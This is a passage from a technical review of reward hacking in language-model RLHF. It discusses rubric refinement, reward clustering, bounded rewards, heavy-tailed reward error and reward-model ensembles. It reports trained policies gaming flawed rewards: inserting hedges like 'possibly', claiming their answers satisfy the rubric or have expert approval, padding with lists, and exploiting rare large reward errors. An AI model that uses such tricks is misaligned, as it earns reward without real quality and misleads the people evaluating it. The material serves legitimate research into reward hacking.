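To test this conclusion, they changed how well a reward could separate very good answers. GPT-4.1 wrote a rubric for each prompt, and the smaller GPT-4.1-mini checked responses against it. To refine a rubric, the researchers showed GPT-4.1 two responses and asked it to turn the differences into new or sharper criteria. The "good" responses came from Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite and the "great" ones from the stronger Gemini 2.5 Pro. The most elaborate version drew on 16 leading models and repeated the refinement several times, each time with the two responses that scored highest on the current rubric.

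One of their medical examples concerns a girl with a dangerous blood clot behind the eye. Two answers both made the right diagnosis, called it an emergency and explained the symptoms, and both scored 18 out of 20. The refined rubric also required answers to call for urgent imaging and to name other nerves the clot might affect. The first answer then scored 25 out of 27 and the second 22, so they received different rewards.

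The researchers used each set of rubrics to train Qwen3-8B-Base, an 8-billion-parameter base model, with GRPO. GPT-4.1 then compared the trained model's responses with those of Qwen3-8B, the post-trained version of the same base model. The table shows how often the trained model won, and how often the rubric's scores matched GPT-4.1's judgment of which of two responses was better. The high-reward pairs came from Qwen3-8B and the low-reward pairs from the base model.

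| Rubric | Wins, general | Wins, health | Wins, finance | Accuracy, high-reward pairs | Accuracy, low-reward pairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Initial | 31.3% | 21.7% | 37.2% | 40.3% | 66.2% |
| One good pair | 33.5% | 22.4% | 39.1% | 42.2% | 67.9% |
| One great pair | 36.8% | 26.5% | 42.2% | 45.8% | 66.7% |
| Four great pairs | 38.7% | 31.4% | 48.9% | 49.2% | 68.9% |
| Four great and diverse pairs | 39.7% | 34.4% | 49.6% | 47.9% | 69.8% |

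Policies improved as the rubrics improved, and accuracy rose about twice as much on the high-reward pairs as on the low-reward ones. The comparison between one good pair and one great pair supports the theory best. Compared with the good pair, the great pair gave higher accuracy on high-reward pairs, lower accuracy on low-reward pairs, and a better policy in all three domains.

The longer runs are more relevant to late reward hacking. With the initial rubrics, or rubrics refined on a single pair, win rates and benchmark scores peaked early and then fell rapidly. With the repeatedly refined rubrics, they stayed high for much longer, although overoptimization still appeared late in training.

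The researchers counted ties as wrong, and rubrics often tie, so 40 percent accuracy on the high-reward pairs does not mean the rubrics did worse than guessing. Counting ties as wrong also makes the improvement hard to interpret. If 30 percent of pairs tied under the initial rubrics and 17 percent under the final ones, both sets would have been right on about 58 percent of the untied pairs, and the whole gain would have come from breaking ties. That would still be an improvement in resolution, but if ties had been decided by coin toss, the score would have risen only from 55 percent to 56.

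GPT-4.1 both wrote the rubrics and judged the results. Zhang and colleagues chose this setup so that disagreement between the rubric writer and the judge could not affect the comparison. But a higher win rate may partly reflect a rubric that captures more of GPT-4.1's preferences. Scores also rose on outside benchmarks with expert-written rubrics, from 0.300 to 0.351 on HealthBench and from 0.269 to 0.302 on a finance benchmark, so a closer match to GPT-4.1's preferences probably doesn't explain all of the gain.

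A model trained only to imitate the great responses, with no reward, won 35.9 percent of general comparisons, 25.8 percent in health and 26.0 percent in finance. Win rates with the best rubrics were only about 4 points higher on general prompts, but almost 24 points higher in finance.

Another result complicates Anthropic's diagnosis that data on the best responses are scarce. In the health domain, the researchers trained ordinary reward models on preferences labelled by GPT-4.1. A reward model trained on pairs of the base model's own responses produced a policy that won 26.8 percent of comparisons, compared with 22.4 percent when the pairs came from Gemini 2.5 Pro. Combining both sets raised the win rate to 30.7 percent but left the HealthBench score unchanged. Excellent examples from another model did not by themselves teach the reward model to judge the best responses from the policy it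 was training. However, the researchers used only about 5,000 of these examples, and they note that other teams have succeeded with far larger sets.

A rubric that separates responses more finely can also cover too few aspects of quality. Two members of the team, Zihao Wang and Yunzhong He, later worked on the experiments of Mahmoud and colleagues. In those experiments, strong judges preferred the trained model only when they graded with the rubric. About 90 percent of the rubrics' weight rewarded responses for including something, and less than 9 percent penalized errors or unwanted content. Both criteria that separated the two answers about the blood clot also reward inclusion. More criteria of this kind would make a rubric finer but would not penalize bloat or errors.

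### Random order and reversed order

In the theorem, the proxy that causes a collapse puts the best responses in exactly the wrong order. It has perfect resolution in the psychometric sense, because reversing that order would give a perfect ranking. A proxy that couldn't tell the best responses apart would put them in an order unrelated to their quality.

The theorem's formula also covers this case, if g(u) stands for the average gold reward of responses with proxy reward u. Suppose the proxy ranks the bottom 80 percent correctly and correctly identifies which responses belong to the top fifth, but orders that top fifth at random. Every value of u above 0.8 then has an average gold reward of 0.9. If the proxy reverses the top fifth instead, a response with proxy reward u has a gold reward of 1.8 − u. Let q = exp(−0.2/β), which is the share of the trained policy's responses that fall outside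 the top fifth. Leaving out terms too small to matter here, the average gold reward is

- random order: 0.9 − q(0.1 + β)
- reversed order: 0.8 + β − q(0.2 + 2β)

| β | KL distance | Perfect ranking | Top fifth in random order | Top fifth reversed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 1.30 | 0.900 | 0.873 | 0.846 |
| 0.07 | 1.66 | 0.930 | 0.890 | 0.850 |
| 0.02 | 2.91 | 0.980 | 0.900 | 0.820 |
| Approaching 0 | No limit | 1.000 | 0.900 | 0.800 |

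If the proxy ranks the top fifth in random order, quality rises and then levels off at 0.9, the average of the top fifth. If it ranks the top fifth in reverse, quality peaks at about 0.851 near β = 0.075 and then falls toward 0.8, because the policy increasingly writes the worst responses in that fifth. The policy would end up no better than it started only if the proxy reversed the entire top half.

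The same distinction holds without assuming that rewards are evenly spread. In the ideal solution, as 1/β increases, the average gold reward changes at a rate equal to the covariance between gold and proxy reward among the policy's current responses. Quality rises if higher-scoring responses still tend to be better, stays level if scores have become unrelated to quality, and falls only if higher-scoring responses tend to be worse. Lost resolution can reduce the covariance to zero but can't make it negative, just as it can lower accuracy to 50 percent but no further. Measuring accuracy during training can therefore help decide between the two accounts.

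In 2022, Bai and colleagues drew a similar conclusion from their accuracy curve. They expected "diminishing returns" from further training once the policy scored highly enough, because good responses are harder to tell apart. Diminishing returns would make improvement level off, but they relied on separate evidence for outright failures of robustness.

A real reward model gives the same response the same score every time, so its ranking of the top responses would be fixed rather than random. The policy might converge on a response with a gold reward of 0.82 for one prompt and 0.98 for another. Over many prompts, the average would still be about 0.9, provided that the favoured responses had no harmful feature in common.

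Ties make a decline even harder to explain by lost resolution, because a group of tied responses gives the policy no training signal. *Reward-Adaptive Co-Evolution of Policy and Rubric* (2026) reports that such groups almost always arise because every response meets every criterion, rather than because the rubric rejects them all. *OPD Before RL* (2026) found that late in one run, all eight responses received full credit for 41.2 percent of prompts. Training would simply have stalled if these responses had been excellent, but at least some of the full marks were probably undeserved. A keyword search flagged about three quarters of the run's responses for claiming to be correct or to satisfy the rubric, and the judge could give such responses high scores.

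### When wrong answers have the highest scores

Yano, Ishibashi and Oyamada (2026), in *Tail Competition Explains Scaling in Best-of-N Sampling for Verifiable Problems*, reached a similar division for questions that have right and wrong answers. Best-of-n sampling succeeds only if the highest-scoring correct response beats the highest-scoring incorrect one. As n grows, this contest depends less on typical scores and more on the extreme upper tails. With normally distributed scores, there are three main outcomes when correct responses score at least as well on average:

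- If correct responses have the higher average and their scores are at least as spread out, accuracy approaches 100 percent.
- If the two distributions are identical, accuracy stays at the share of correct responses in the samples.
- If correct responses have the higher average but incorrect ones are more spread out, accuracy rises at first and eventually falls toward zero.

In the last case, incorrect responses begin to catch up at roughly

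n* = exp[(μc − μw)² / (2(σw − σc)²)],

where μc and μw are the average scores of correct and incorrect responses, and σc and σw are the standard deviations. Suppose correct responses score 1 point higher on average, with a standard deviation of 1. If the standard deviation for incorrect responses is 1.25, n* is about 3,000. If it is 1.3, n* is about 260. Yet both reward models would rank about 73 percent of random pairs correctly. The formula gives only the rough scale of the turning point, but the example strongly supports the idea that average accuracy says little about late optimization.

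It also shows that a model can be right on most pairs and still rank the top responses wrongly, even if nobody builds in a reversal. When the scores of incorrect responses are more spread out than those of correct ones, the very highest scores go mostly to incorrect responses. *Catastrophic Goodhart* (2024) describes an artificial case in which errors that average zero at every level of quality have a similar effect, because they are larger for middling responses than for extreme ones. By contrast, an exact plateau in the normal case requires identical distributions, which Yano and colleagues expect to be very rare.

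The extreme tail also matters because real training can go far beyond the distances in the table. In the model of Zhang and colleagues, a KL distance of 10 confines most of the policy's output to roughly the top 1 in 60,000 of the starting policy's responses, and the runs of Wolf and colleagues reached distances above 200. The best responses at such distances were almost certainly absent from the reward model's training data, so it is hard to separate poor ranking at the top from the effects of unfamiliarity. A test on pairs from a good model, like the one in the rubric experiments, covers responses that are much less extreme.

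Lost resolution could still start a decline in quality if the reward model also has a bias. Suppose its score is k times quality plus response length, and longer responses from the current policy tend to be worse. If quality has a variance of 1 and its covariance with length is −0.3, the covariance between quality and score is k − 0.3. When k is 0.5, this covariance is 0.2 and quality improves with training. If k drops to 0.1 among the best responses, the covariance becomes −0.2 and quality falls, even though the preference for length has not changed.

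## The view that reward models see differences that do not matter

Viswanathan, Wang and colleagues (2026) argue in *Discretizing Reward Models* that many popular reward models give different scores to equally good responses, and that this leads to reward hacking. A policy trained on such scores learns something unrelated to quality.

The main example is the prompt "Name a winner at Wimbledon 2019", which has several correct answers because the tournament awards singles and doubles titles. Skywork V1, a leading public reward model, gave −1.3 to Novak Djokovic, −1.7 to Barbora Strýcová, −8.2 to Hsieh Su-wei, −15.4 to Juan Sebastián Cabal and −19.3 to Robert Farah. All five won a title, and Strýcová and Hsieh won theirs together. Under the Bradley-Terry formula, the gap between Djokovic and Farah means odds of about 66 million to one that a person would prefer the answer Djokovic. Farah scored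 below Jack Sock (−18.8) but above Martina Hingis (−21.9), neither of whom won.

Suppose a policy trained with GRPO samples four correct answers to a question: Djokovic, Strýcová, Hsieh and Cabal. Their advantages are 0.93, 0.86, −0.27 and −1.52, so the update pushes the policy strongly away from Cabal, even though that answer is correct. With the true rewards, all four would tie and the policy would not change.

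The scores may partly reflect which facts Skywork V1 has learned. If it has little information about who won the men's doubles, Farah's low score comes from that gap rather than from a preference for singles champions, and the remedy would be a reward model with more factual information.

### Discriminative ability and specificity

Viswanathan and colleagues measure the two kinds of error separately. Let u be a response's true utility, r its reward, and ε a tolerance, the largest reward gap that still counts as a tie. For two responses a and b to the same prompt,

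- discriminative ability = P(r(a) > r(b) + ε, given that u(a) > u(b))
- specificity = P(|r(a) − r(b)| ≤ ε, given that u(a) = u(b))

Oversensitivity is one minus specificity. The full Wimbledon example has six correct and two wrong answers. At a tolerance of 3 points, Skywork V1 separated 83 percent of the unequal pairs correctly but treated only 25 percent of the equal pairs as ties. A larger tolerance raises specificity but lowers discriminative ability, so neither number is very informative without the other, as with invariance and sensitivity in AI judges.

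Accuracy over all pairs is an average of the two measures, weighted by how common equal and unequal pairs are. If a third of pairs are equal, a reward model that ranks all the others correctly but never gives a tie is right on 67 percent of pairs. Its accuracy would be 100 percent on a benchmark that leaves out equal pairs.

### Perfect ranking with spurious gaps

To show that good ranking doesn't prevent oversensitivity, Viswanathan and colleagues write the reward as

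r = s·u + d + η,

where u takes whole-number values, s is the reward for one step of utility, d is a constant, and η is the part of the score that has nothing to do with utility. Suppose s is 10, d is 0, and η always lies between −5 and 5. Wrong answers, with u = 0, then score between −5 and 5, and correct ones, with u = 1, score between 5 and 15. Every correct answer outscores every wrong one, yet two correct answers can differ by almost 10 points.

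If η is spread evenly over its range and the tolerance ε is measured in units of s, discriminative ability between neighbouring classes is 1 − ε²/2 and specificity is ε(2 − ε). A tolerance of 1 point (ε = 0.1) gives a discriminative ability of 99.5 percent but a specificity of only 19 percent. Whatever the tolerance, the average of the two is at most 83 percent. But both reach 100 percent if each score above 5 is replaced with 1 and each score below 5 with 0.

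Real noise has no such sharp limit. If η is normal with a standard deviation of half a step, the best cut-off ranks the better response strictly ahead in 71 percent of unequal pairs, against 92 percent for the raw scores. Most of this loss comes from ties, and the share ranked the wrong way round falls from 8 to 2.5 percent. Among equal pairs, 73 percent now tie.

Although the mathematics treats η as random, η is a fixed function of the response, so a policy can learn to raise it. Viswanathan and colleagues are concerned with cases where raising η is easier than raising utility. For instance, adding "possibly" to an answer takes less skill than solving the problem. Once every response to a prompt is correct, their scores differ only because of η.

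This explains how optimization gets wasted, but it doesn't explain why quality would fall if the noise η is bounded. Under that bound, any response in a higher class outscores any response in a lower one, so reward and utility can't have a negative covariance, and the highest-scoring response is always among the best. Quality could fall if η exceeded the bound on the responses that optimization finds, or if a habit that is harmless on some prompts spread to others where it does damage.

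### Where spurious differences come from

Some arguments for this view start with the labels used to train reward models. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (2026) warns that annotators who are unsure but must give a rating may not be expressing any preference, and that those short of time may rely on superficial features. *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* (2026) cites evidence that annotators favour text that a base model assigns high probability, even when both responses are equally correct. A reward model that fitted such choices perfectly would still score conventional answers higher.

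A reward model's scores also depend on the base model it was built on. *RewardBench 2* compared how reward models built on different base models scored responses from eight language models to 977 prompts. Reward models ranked text from their own model family higher than other reward models did.

OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) describes a possible case in ChatGPT, where use of the word "goblin" rose 175 percent after the launch of GPT-5.1. The optional "Nerdy" personality produced only 2.5 percent of responses but two thirds of the mentions of "goblin". In 76.2 percent of the datasets OpenAI audited, the reward meant to encourage this personality tended to score responses that mentioned goblins or gremlins above other responses to the same task. Mentions grew at nearly the same relative rate without the Nerdy prompt as with it. OpenAI attributes this to transfer from the Nerdy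 training, possibly reinforced when it reused the model's responses as training data.

OpenAI's account shows that a small preference in a reward can become a widespread habit, even where the reward never applied. It is weaker evidence that reward models are oversensitive, because OpenAI does not report that the compared responses were equally good. A reward for playful language might also legitimately favour a goblin metaphor.

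### The Ties subset of RewardBench 2

Few benchmarks test whether a reward model treats equal responses equally. RewardBench 2 has a subset for this called Ties, with 102 prompts such as "Name a color of the rainbow", which has seven correct answers and endless wrong ones. The score has two parts:

- Accuracy, with a weight of 0.6, is the share of prompts on which every correct answer outscores every wrong one.
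- Margin, with a weight of 0.4, is the share on which the gap between the lowest correct answer and the highest wrong one exceeds the spread among the correct answers.

The margin is meant to make the push toward correct answers stronger than the push toward a particular correct answer. But a reward model can pass and still score some correct answers much higher than others. Suppose three correct answers score 5, 6 and 8, and the best wrong answer scores 1. The gap between the lowest correct answer and the best wrong one is 4, which exceeds the spread of 3 among the correct answers. The Bradley-Terry formula still gives the top answer a 95 percent chance of beating the lowest correct one.

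Viswanathan and colleagues therefore applied their own measures to the same prompts. They rescaled the rewards for each prompt, set the tolerance at 10 percent of the spread, and assumed that all correct answers were equally good and all wrong answers equally bad. Treating all wrong answers as equally bad is rather strict, because a reward model then counts as oversensitive if it scores a nearly correct answer above a nonsensical one.

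### Reward clustering

Their remedy, reward clustering, needs no new training of the reward model. It replaces the scores within each group of responses as follows:

1. The reward model scores each response four more times with dropout, which randomly switches off 2 percent of the network's units. The standard deviation of these scores serves as an estimate of the uncertainty.
2. Treating each reward as normally distributed, the method calculates the probability that two responses' rewards lie within a distance Δ of each other.
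3. It merges responses into clusters, requiring this probability to exceed a minimum p* for every pair in a cluster.
4. It ranks the clusters by average reward and gives their members whole-number rewards in that order.

For Skywork V1, Δ was 10 and p* was 0.8. If every score had a dropout standard deviation of 1, responses up to about 8.8 points apart could share a cluster. The method would then sort the seven Wimbledon answers above into two clusters, with Djokovic, Strýcová and Hsieh in the top one and Cabal, Farah and the two wrong answers in the bottom one. This would remove the spurious gaps between the first three but also erase the real difference between Cabal and Sock.

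The dropout step appears to contribute little. Results were almost the same with 3 to 12 passes, and simply averaging several dropout scores didn't help. Dropout also can't reveal a stable bias. If a reward model consistently overrates long responses, its scores may hardly vary between passes, and the resulting score gap will disappear only if it falls within Δ.

The table shows the effect on four public reward models, with all figures in percent.

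| Reward model | Discriminative ability, raw → clustered | Specificity, raw → clustered | Standard Ties score, raw → clustered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork V1 | 99.2 → 97.4 | 42.4 → 52.5 | 80.2 → 69.8 |
| Skywork V2 | 98.1 → 96.0 | 45.2 → 50.4 | 71.4 → 56.7 |
| GRM | 97.0 → 82.6 | 41.4 → 78.5 | 67.7 → 45.1 |
| ArmoRM | 93.3 → 85.4 | 35.4 → 56.0 | 49.4 → 43.7 |

The average of discriminative ability and specificity rose for all four models, but that average gives the two equal weight. If they are instead weighted by how often unequal and equal pairs occur, respectively, clustering helps Skywork V1 when more than about 15 percent of pairs are equal, and the other three when more than about 28 percent are. Clustering would therefore be more useful late in training if the policy's responses do become equal in quality.

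The standard Ties score fell for every model, mainly because its accuracy part requires every correct answer to be ahead of every wrong one. For Skywork V1, that part fell from 99.0 to 74.5 percent, so on about a quarter of prompts, clustering left some correct answer no longer ahead of every wrong one. The size of Skywork V1's gain is also uncertain, because in the test of different numbers of dropout passes, the default setting gave 98.2 percent discriminative ability and only 43.6 percent specificity.

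### The hedging experiment

Viswanathan and colleagues next built a case in which they knew which differences were spurious. They collected responses to prompts with precise instructions that a program could check, and sorted the responses by whether they followed the instructions and whether they used hedging words such as "possibly" and "maybe". Most of the training pairs set a correct response against an incorrect one. The rest set a hedged response against an equally correct confident one, with the hedged one labelled better. They trained one reward model on a 90–10 mixture of the two kinds of pair and another on an 80–20 mixture.

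Policies trained on the raw rewards became better at following instructions at first, then got worse. With the 80–20 mixture, they also hedged more and more. By step 112, one policy was inserting "possibly" throughout its explanation of a riddle whose answer was a casino. A policy trained on clustered rewards answered "casino" by step 64, and its answer did not change after that. Its task performance held up, although it still learned to hedge a little. The raw rewards did less damage with the 90–10 mixture.

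Clipping, which limits the most extreme scores, worked well with the 90–10 mixture but very badly with the 80–20 one. Viswanathan and colleagues suggest that when the spurious preference is strong, clipping may remove more of the reward for correctness than of the reward for hedging.

A program checked the outcome, so this is good evidence that rewarding differences between equally correct responses can eventually harm correctness. But the reward model consistently favored one feature, so the experiment can't show that scattered, unrelated differences between equal responses would do similar harm.

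### Training with public reward models

In a more realistic test, Viswanathan and colleagues used the four public reward models to train Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct with GRPO on 60,000 prompts, half of them ordinary user requests. They tried two strengths of KL penalty and tested the policies on instruction following, school mathematics and competition mathematics (MATH). Clustering improved scores in 10 of the 24 comparisons by more than one standard deviation over three runs, and they report no significant losses.

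One standard deviation over three runs is a lenient test, and it also makes losses easy to miss. The MATH results show both problems. Llama scored 47.2 percent before training. Each figure below is an average with its standard deviation.

| Reward model | KL penalty | Raw reward | Clustered reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork V1 | Low | 48.0 ± 1.3 | 49.6 ± 0.5 |
| Skywork V2 | Low | 50.1 ± 1.6 | 47.8 ± 1.5 |
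| GRM | Low | 39.5 ± 0.9 | 45.9 ± 1.4 |
| ArmoRM | Low | 19.1 ± 27.0 | 38.0 ± 2.3 |
| Skywork V1 | High | 51.9 ± 0.3 | 52.6 ± 0.4 |
| Skywork V2 | High | 51.6 ± 0.8 | 33.4 ± 28.3 |
| GRM | High | 48.5 ± 0.3 | 49.0 ± 0.5 |
| ArmoRM | High | 20.8 ± 16.8 | 45.1 ± 1.5 |

With Skywork V2 and the high penalty, the clustered average fell by 18 points because one run produced answers to the worked examples in the prompt instead of the question. That run made the standard deviation so large that the drop doesn't count as significant. The same failure occurred with raw rewards, so clustering may not have caused it.

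The clearest gains came with GRM and ArmoRM, the models whose specificity had improved most, which fits the theory. But clustering mostly limited the damage, since the clustered policies usually still scored below the untrained model. With GRM's raw reward, raising the KL penalty helped more than clustering did, taking the MATH score from 39.5 to 48.5 percent. Clustering also creates ties, so some of its benefit may come from updating the policy less. Comparing policies at equal KL distances would help settle this.

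### Bounded rewards and other remedies

A related approach keeps the reward continuous but makes differences between high scores count for less. Fu, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Reward Shaping to Mitigate Reward Hacking in RLHF*, subtract the score of a reference response from the policy's score and pass the result through the logistic function:

shaped reward = 1 / (1 + exp(−(r − r_ref))).

This is the Bradley-Terry probability that the new response beats the reference. The shaped reward rises from 0.50 to 0.73 as the policy's lead grows from 0 to 1, but by only 0.004 as the lead grows from 5 to 6. Fu and colleagues chose this shape because they found that optimizing high rewards was more likely to lead to hacking than optimizing low ones.

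Fu and colleagues tested bounded rewards on a 2-billion-parameter model with PPO, a reinforcement learning algorithm that trains a second network, the critic, to predict rewards. After one pass through the data, the policy trained on raw rewards won 0.1 percent of length-adjusted comparisons with its starting point, while the policy trained on bounded rewards won 70.8 percent. The effect was smaller with GRPO, which has no critic. They conclude that steadier critic training accounts for much of the benefit, so the PPO result only partly supports the idea that differences among high scores are spurious. The effect may also be smaller with GRPO because it rescales each group's scores, which could undo the bounding.

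*Jointly Reinforcing Diversity and Quality in Language Model Generations* (2025) tested the effect of that rescaling by removing the division by the group's standard deviation. This raised a policy's win rate from 57.0 to 61.2 percent when a noisy reward model supplied the rewards, but made little difference on mathematics problems with exact right-or-wrong rewards.

Evidence from image generation complicates the case for merging. Wang, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Pref-GRPO*, also blame reward hacking on tiny score differences that GRPO magnifies, but their remedy spreads rewards further apart. A preference model compares every pair of images in a group, and each image's reward is the share of comparisons it wins. This reduced reward hacking and improved how well the images matched the prompts. If separating similar outputs were always harmful, the method should have made reward hacking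 worse. Comparing close outputs directly may rank them more reliably than scoring each one alone.

### What merging can erase

The theory behind clustering assumes that responses fall into a limited number of classes, with every member of a class equally good. Viswanathan and colleagues defend this by arguing that people can perceive only a limited number of differences. But responses that people can't tell apart don't necessarily form classes. Any division of Luce's 401 cups of coffee must separate some neighbours that nobody can tell apart. Clustering would give those neighbours rewards a full point apart, while giving the same reward to more distant cups within one cluster. The assumption suits a request to name a colour much better than a request for medical advice.

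Whole-number ranks also discard the size of the gaps between clusters. In a group of eight responses where one is in a higher cluster than the rest, GRPO gives that response an advantage of 2.65 whether it originally led by 11 or 40 points.

Right-or-wrong rewards, the coarsest kind, leave out real differences between responses that a policy could learn from. *PAPO* (2026) points out that a rigorous derivation and a lucky guess receive the same reward if both reach the correct answer. As a 7-billion-parameter model improved, the share of its training examples that provided no signal rose from about 40 to 69 percent, and its accuracy levelled off.

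The training evidence for clustering is also narrow. Every experiment used the same base model and training algorithm, and the tests had checkable answers. Viswanathan and colleagues acknowledge that clustering could slow learning and lower the best performance a policy reaches.

### Finer ranking and fewer spurious gaps

Irrelevant variation in a model's rewards can create both the need for finer ranking at the top and the need for fewer distinctions, so the two demands are compatible. The reward model in the earlier example has a just-noticeable difference of 2.0 quality points, and its reward gaps between equally good responses have a standard deviation of 1.5. At a tolerance of 0.5, its specificity is 26 percent. If better training halves the irrelevant variation, the just-noticeable difference falls to 1.0 and specificity rises to 50 percent. Clustering, unlike better training, adds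 no information about quality, so it mostly reduces one kind of error by increasing the other.

Rubrics refined on excellent responses are meant to supply that information, and they can leave responses tied when no criterion separates them. Developers can therefore combine the two approaches by adding criteria for differences that matter and merging scores where they have no reliable way to choose between responses.

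They conflict when real differences exist but the reward model detects them poorly. If it ranks close pairs correctly 60 percent of the time, treating those pairs as ties discards a weak but real signal. This would slow the policy's progress if the errors are scattered, but if most of them favour longer responses, stopping at a tie may be safer.

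## The view that systematic error, not coarse discrimination, drives reward hacking

Treating close scores as ties protects a policy only from small errors. If a reward model overrates a bad response by a wide margin, the reward gap is too large to be treated as a tie under any sensible tolerance. On this view, most reward hacking exploits these large errors, so it hardly matters how finely the model separates responses of nearly equal quality. The judge in *MetaRubric*, for example, made such an error when it gave credit for criteria even though the response contained none of the required content.

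### One overrated response in ten thousand

A hypothetical example shows how little resolution can matter. Suppose a reward model gives ordinary responses exactly their gold rewards, which are spread evenly between 0 and 1. One response in 10,000 uses a trick, such as claiming that experts have checked the answer. Its gold reward is 0, but the reward model gives it a 2. Only about one random pair in 5,000 includes the trick, so the model ranks at least 99.98 percent of pairs correctly, and an ordinary benchmark would probably not reveal the error.

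The ideal policy under a KL penalty of strength β again weights each response by exp(r/β). The trick scores one point higher than the best ordinary response, so as β falls, its share eventually overtakes all the others.

| Optimization strength, 1/β | Responses that use the trick | Average gold reward | Average proxy reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.01% | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 2 | 0.2% | 0.66 | 0.66 |
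| 4 | 2% | 0.75 | 0.80 |
| 5 | 7% | 0.75 | 0.89 |
| 7 | 43% | 0.49 | 1.35 |
| 10 | 96% | 0.04 | 1.95 |

The gold reward rises to a peak of about 0.76 and then collapses, while the proxy reward keeps rising. Gao and colleagues found the same general pattern, but here the reward model can detect any difference between ordinary responses. The decline comes late only because the trick is rare at first.

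A psychometric function would fail to reveal this problem, because the trick would count as a lapse and barely affect the threshold. Optimization makes the responses that cause a reward model's lapses more common, whereas a human observer's blink has no further consequences.

### Light and heavy tails

*Catastrophic Goodhart* examines which kinds of error can ruin optimization. It writes the proxy reward as U = V + X, where V is a response's true value and X is the error. If V and X are independent, the outcome depends on the tails of their distributions, meaning how quickly extreme values become rare. A distribution is heavy-tailed if the probability of exceeding x eventually shrinks more slowly than exp(−cx) for every positive c. The lognormal distribution is heavy-tailed, and the normal distribution is light-tailed.

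Light-tailed, independent error wastes some optimization but does not reverse its effect, as with the normally distributed noise considered earlier. The paper proves more generally that if this error and true value are both light-tailed, and true value has no upper limit, weakening the KL penalty raises expected true value without limit.

When error is heavy-tailed, a very high proxy reward almost always comes from an enormous error, rather than from a fairly large error on a fairly good response. If true value has a sufficiently lighter tail than the error, selecting for ever higher proxy rewards brings the average true value back to its level before selection. The paper calls this outcome catastrophic Goodhart, after Goodhart's law that a measure stops being a good one when it becomes a target.

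A KL penalty can't rule out a policy that gains proxy reward from rare, large errors in the preference model while nearly all its responses stay as good as before. Suppose the model overrates a response by more than t with probability 1/t³. A policy could write responses overrated by more than 1,000 one percent of the time and otherwise behave as before. Its average proxy reward would rise by about 15, at a KL distance of about 0.15, which is less than that of best-of-2 sampling. If it instead wrote responses overrated by more than a million once in 100,000 times, the gain would be the same and the KL distance would fall to about 0.0003.

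The theorem proves that such policies exist, but training may not find them. *Catastrophic Goodhart* suggests that a penalty of fixed strength would more likely let both the reward and the KL distance grow, possibly along with true value. It predicts worse results when developers hold the distance at a fixed target. More extreme hacks then use up more of that distance, leaving less for other changes to the policy. Once the proxy reward is large, lowering the quality of other responses also reduces the reward less than hacking less often would.

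To find out which case applies in practice, the researchers tested two public reward models, one with 1.4 billion parameters and Starling, with 7 billion. They scored 30,000 sequences of random tokens with each model, and 16,000 texts written by a chat model with Starling. The scores looked roughly normal, except that Starling's scores for random tokens were ambiguous. The researchers also searched for token sequences that Starling would score highly. The best scored 2.24, compared with an average of 0.33, but the chat model was extremely unlikely to write it. Using it in one percent of responses would raise the average reward by only about 0.02, at a KL distance of 13. At the same distance, a policy could instead produce only responses from roughly the top 1 in 600,000 of its ordinary ones.

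Gao and colleagues observed a decline that could not occur if error were light-tailed and independent of true value. *Catastrophic Goodhart* therefore infers that if error is light-tailed, it depends on true value. The trick in the table is an example of such error. The error never exceeds 2, so its tail is as light as possible, but it occurs only on worthless responses. If responses of every quality used the trick equally often, the optimized policy would write excellent answers that also claimed expert approval.

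The inference is reasonable but not secure, because the tests measured the tails of the reward rather than those of the error, and covered only two models, both old and small by current standards. *Catastrophic Goodhart* acknowledges that a stronger search might have found heavier tails, and that OpenAI's reward models may have had heavy-tailed errors even if these two did not.

### Unbiased errors that still do harm

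A reward model's error can depend on true value without being biased, though people usually picture this dependence as a bias, such as a preference for length that rewards padding. In the artificial case mentioned earlier, from a footnote in *Catastrophic Goodhart*, true value is normal with mean 0 and variance 1. The error is normal with mean 0 and variance 4 for responses with true values between −1 and 1, and zero for all others. The reward model is therefore right on average at every level of quality, and it scores the best and worst responses perfectly.

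The table gives the result of keeping only responses whose proxy reward is above a threshold.

| Threshold | Responses kept | Middling share of those kept | Average true value |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100% | 68% | 0 |
| 1 | 37% | 58% | 0.74 |
| 2 | 14% | 83% | 0.57 |
| 3 | 5% | 97% | 0.34 |
| 4 | 1.8% | 99.8% | 0.32 |
| 10 | About 1 in 2 million | Almost 100% | 0.57 |

Mild selection works well because it removes the bad responses. Stronger selection then favours middling responses whose errors raise their scores, because errors of 3 are much more common among these responses than true values of 4 are among all responses. At this stage, the average true value falls as the score rises, from 0.87 for responses that score exactly 2 to 0.45 for those that score exactly 3.

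The limit under ever stronger selection is 1, the top of the middling range, not zero as the footnote states. Responses near the top of that range need slightly less luck to pass a high threshold. The correction has little practical importance, because the average falls by more than half before it recovers, and it doesn't regain its peak until the threshold is about 20, which fewer than one response in 10²⁰ would pass.

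Uneven resolution can therefore cause a decline by itself when the noise is among middling responses, because it lets them displace the best ones. The argument that reward models cannot rank the best responses might suggest the opposite pattern, with the noise among the best. Such noise would limit further gains, but if it affected only responses with a true value above 1, everything that passed a threshold above 1 would still be excellent, with an average true value of at least 1.5.

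Few studies measure which pattern real reward models have. In the programming experiment by Zhang, Shen and colleagues, correctness varied most between repetitions for responses with middling rewards, which is weak evidence of the harmful pattern. However, they grouped responses by reward rather than true quality, so a response of middling quality with a large positive error would have appeared in their high-reward group.

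### Errors that reward models share

If each reward model made different errors, combining several models would remove most of those errors. Suppose one of five models overrates the trick and scores it 2, while the other four score it 0. The trick's average score is then 0.4, well below that of a good response, and its lowest score is 0. But if all five models score it 2, no way of combining their scores will help.

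Early experiments with such ensembles found errors of both kinds. Coste, Anwar and colleagues repeated the design of Gao and colleagues with groups of reward models in *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization* (2023). They scored each response by either the lowest score in the group or the average minus a penalty for disagreement. This practically eliminated the decline in gold reward in best-of-n sampling. In reinforcement learning, it reduced the decline, and adding a small KL penalty prevented it.

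In *Helping or Herding?*, Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023) were less optimistic about ensembles. Reward models that performed about equally well on ordinary test pairs gave very different rewards to the answers of an optimized policy, so combining them in an ensemble helped. It helped more when the members started from separately pretrained language models than when they differed only in their fine-tuning. But some hacks survived in every ensemble because all the members made the same mistake. For example, policies trained for helpfulness wrote more and more of their answers as lists.

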